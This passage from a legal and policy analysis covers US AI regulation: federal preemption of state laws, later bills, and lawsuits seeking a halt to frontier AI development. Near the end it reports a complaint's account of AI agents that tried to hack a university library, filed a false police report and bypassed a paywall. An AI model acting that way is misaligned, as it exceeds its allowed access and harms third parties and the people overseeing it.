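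Much would have depended on the words "specifically regulating", which no earlier preemption law had used. Bullock thinks courts would have considered a state law's effect as well as its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which involved a federal law that barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned slaughterhouses from processing animals that could not walk, and had banned the sale of meat from those animals. The Supreme Court held that federal law displaced even the sales ban, because in effect it regulated how slaughterhouses operated. A state ban on the sale of badly trained chatbots might have met the same objection.

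| State rule | Kind of harm | Likely effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Catastrophe | Federal rules take their place |
| Texas's ban on developing AI intended to make child abuse images or illegal deepfakes | Case A | Almost certainly displaced, according to Bullock |
| Chatbot laws that protect children, such as Idaho's | Case B | Disputed: DLA Piper expects them to survive, Bullock is unsure |
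| Negligence and product liability | All four cases | Kept |

The draft's sponsors said it would "federalize" the three frontier laws. Roll Call notes that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) stated that the Illinois law would survive, but this is hard to reconcile with the draft's wording or the lawyers' analyses.

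Keeping common-law claims while displacing statutes would also have been strange, because a jury could still have made a developer pay after a death for not training its model differently, but the state's legislature could not have required that training beforehand. This arrangement makes some sense if legislators are more likely than juries to impose bad rules on a whole industry, but it means that state law could address the training only after someone was hurt.

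The draft did contain rules on misuse. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists heavier penalties for using AI to commit fraud or impersonate a federal official, which would have fallen on the person who misused the model. The summary also shows that the outside auditors would have been immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, so losing their licence would have been the only penalty for careless work.

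### Why the draft met opposition

Several groups worried about catastrophe refused the bargain, even though it offered them a federal safety regime. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that it did not justify preemption, partly because state laws did far more for child safety and consumers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Their refusal is some of the best evidence against the displacement theory, because these groups gave up a gain on their main concern partly to protect laws on other issues.

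Two union leaders called the draft a giveaway to the industry, and Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that the federal government would have enough staff to enforce the new duties. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours.

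The timing was another weakness. The preemption clause would have expired after three years, which Trahan's office said would force Congress to stay engaged. But the federal duties on safety frameworks and audits would have ended also after three years, according to DLA Piper. If Congress had then failed to agree, companies would have faced no federal rules, and states would have had to start enforcing theirs again.

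Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that the draft would still do more harm than good. His main objection was that it would block laws that state legislatures would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when the dangers may be greater and harder to deny. He also thought it made no political sense to ask people to give up popular child safety laws in exchange for a bill with no child safety provisions. He would have supported a trade that displaced only the three frontier laws. That trade seems sensible, because it would replace each rule with a stronger one of the same kind.

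### The administration's campaign against state laws

The White House had wanted much broader preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, even after negotiators offered to shorten it to five years. President Trump then pursued part of this goal without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The Justice Department later supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on nudification apps.

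An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so states mostly kept regulating. The order also asked for a legislative proposal that would spare state child safety laws, evidently because even a government hostile to state regulation thought attacking them would be too politically damaging. If everyday rules like these are politically safer than frontier rules, then putting both in the same bill helps protect the frontier rules, but they are more exposed if someone offers to drop them in exchange for keeping the everyday rules.

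### Why the December bills leave stronger state laws standing

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act of July 2026 covered only one part of their earlier draft (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the act still aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state regulation. By December Trahan had dropped that aim. The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and her revised bill would all let states keep stronger laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

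The most likely explanation is that the balance of power had changed. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill in the weeks between the election and the new Congress, and that FRONTIER was one of the candidates. Democrats then won both houses, so they no longer had to accept preemption to get a frontier bill written, and the reaction in June had shown them the political consequences of accepting it. They may still have to accept it to get a bill signed, since the president has a veto.

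If state laws stay in place, a developer may have to report the same incident to several governments under different deadlines. This burden should be bearable, because the three state laws are very similar and their main duties apply only to large companies. The benefit is larger for everyday harms, because a state could require safer training of chatbots without first having to prove that its law was about deployment.

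The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest towards combining the two kinds of rule, because it includes both government testing and developer liability. An agent's break-in would fall under both parts, which would close most of the gap in case D.

### Using consumer law to seek a halt

Some plaintiffs are asking courts, rather than legislators, to combine the two kinds of rule. Florida's civil suit against OpenAI concerns school shootings, self-harm and addiction among young users, but in September the state also asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in November. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October over harm to its users want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving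 models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

These requests go well beyond the injuries alleged. A court normally fits an order to the wrong the plaintiff has proved. Evidence that ChatGPT coached a teenager to self-harm would support an order to fix ChatGPT, but it does not show that a self-improving model would escape control.

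A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November focuses mainly on the danger of future models. Four non-profits, including Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and the child safety group Heat Initiative, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They are not seeking damages.

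Their legal basis is California's Unfair Competition Law, which people more often use against misleading advertisements and hidden fees. It forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, so a plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws. The non-profits say the companies are creating a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. Courts have applied this doctrine to polluted rivers and, with mixed results, to opioids.

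The evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) ranges from small incidents to fears of catastrophe. The complaint describes AI agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. It also quotes the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

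The plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property, as California requires of private parties who use this law. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat, which may be enough. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court counted staff time as such a loss when an organisation had spent it responding to a practice that threatened its mission, as long as that work was separate from the lawsuit.

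The plaintiffs will find it much harder to win the order they want. The incidents are real but mostly minor, and a judge could address them by requiring tests to be better isolated. The catastrophe they fear would justify a halt, but it has not happened, and the main evidence for it is what experts and executives believe. A company that tells investors its product could cause uninsurable harm will find it awkward to tell a judge that the fear is speculative, but an opinion about the future of AI is not an admission that a particular model is a nuisance today. California courts also sometimes decline to settle complex economic policy under the Unfair Competition Law, and whether to halt an industry is plainly a question of complex economic policy.

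The companies may argue that California considered catastrophic risk when it passed SB 53, chose reporting duties and let development continue, so a judge should not overrule the legislature. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the state's Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that another statute clearly permits. But the court added that a statute does not permit something merely by failing to prohibit it. The plaintiffs seem to have the stronger argument here, because SB 53 sets conditions on releasing a frontier model but does not expressly permit a company that meets them to create a nuisance.

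The Great American AI Act would probably not have stopped the lawsuit, even though the plaintiffs are asking for the strictest possible limit on development. The draft Act left generally applicable laws in force, and the Unfair Competition Law applies to every business in California. The companies would have replied that an order against training new models regulates development no matter which statute it is based on, much as California's ban on selling meat regulated slaughterhouses.
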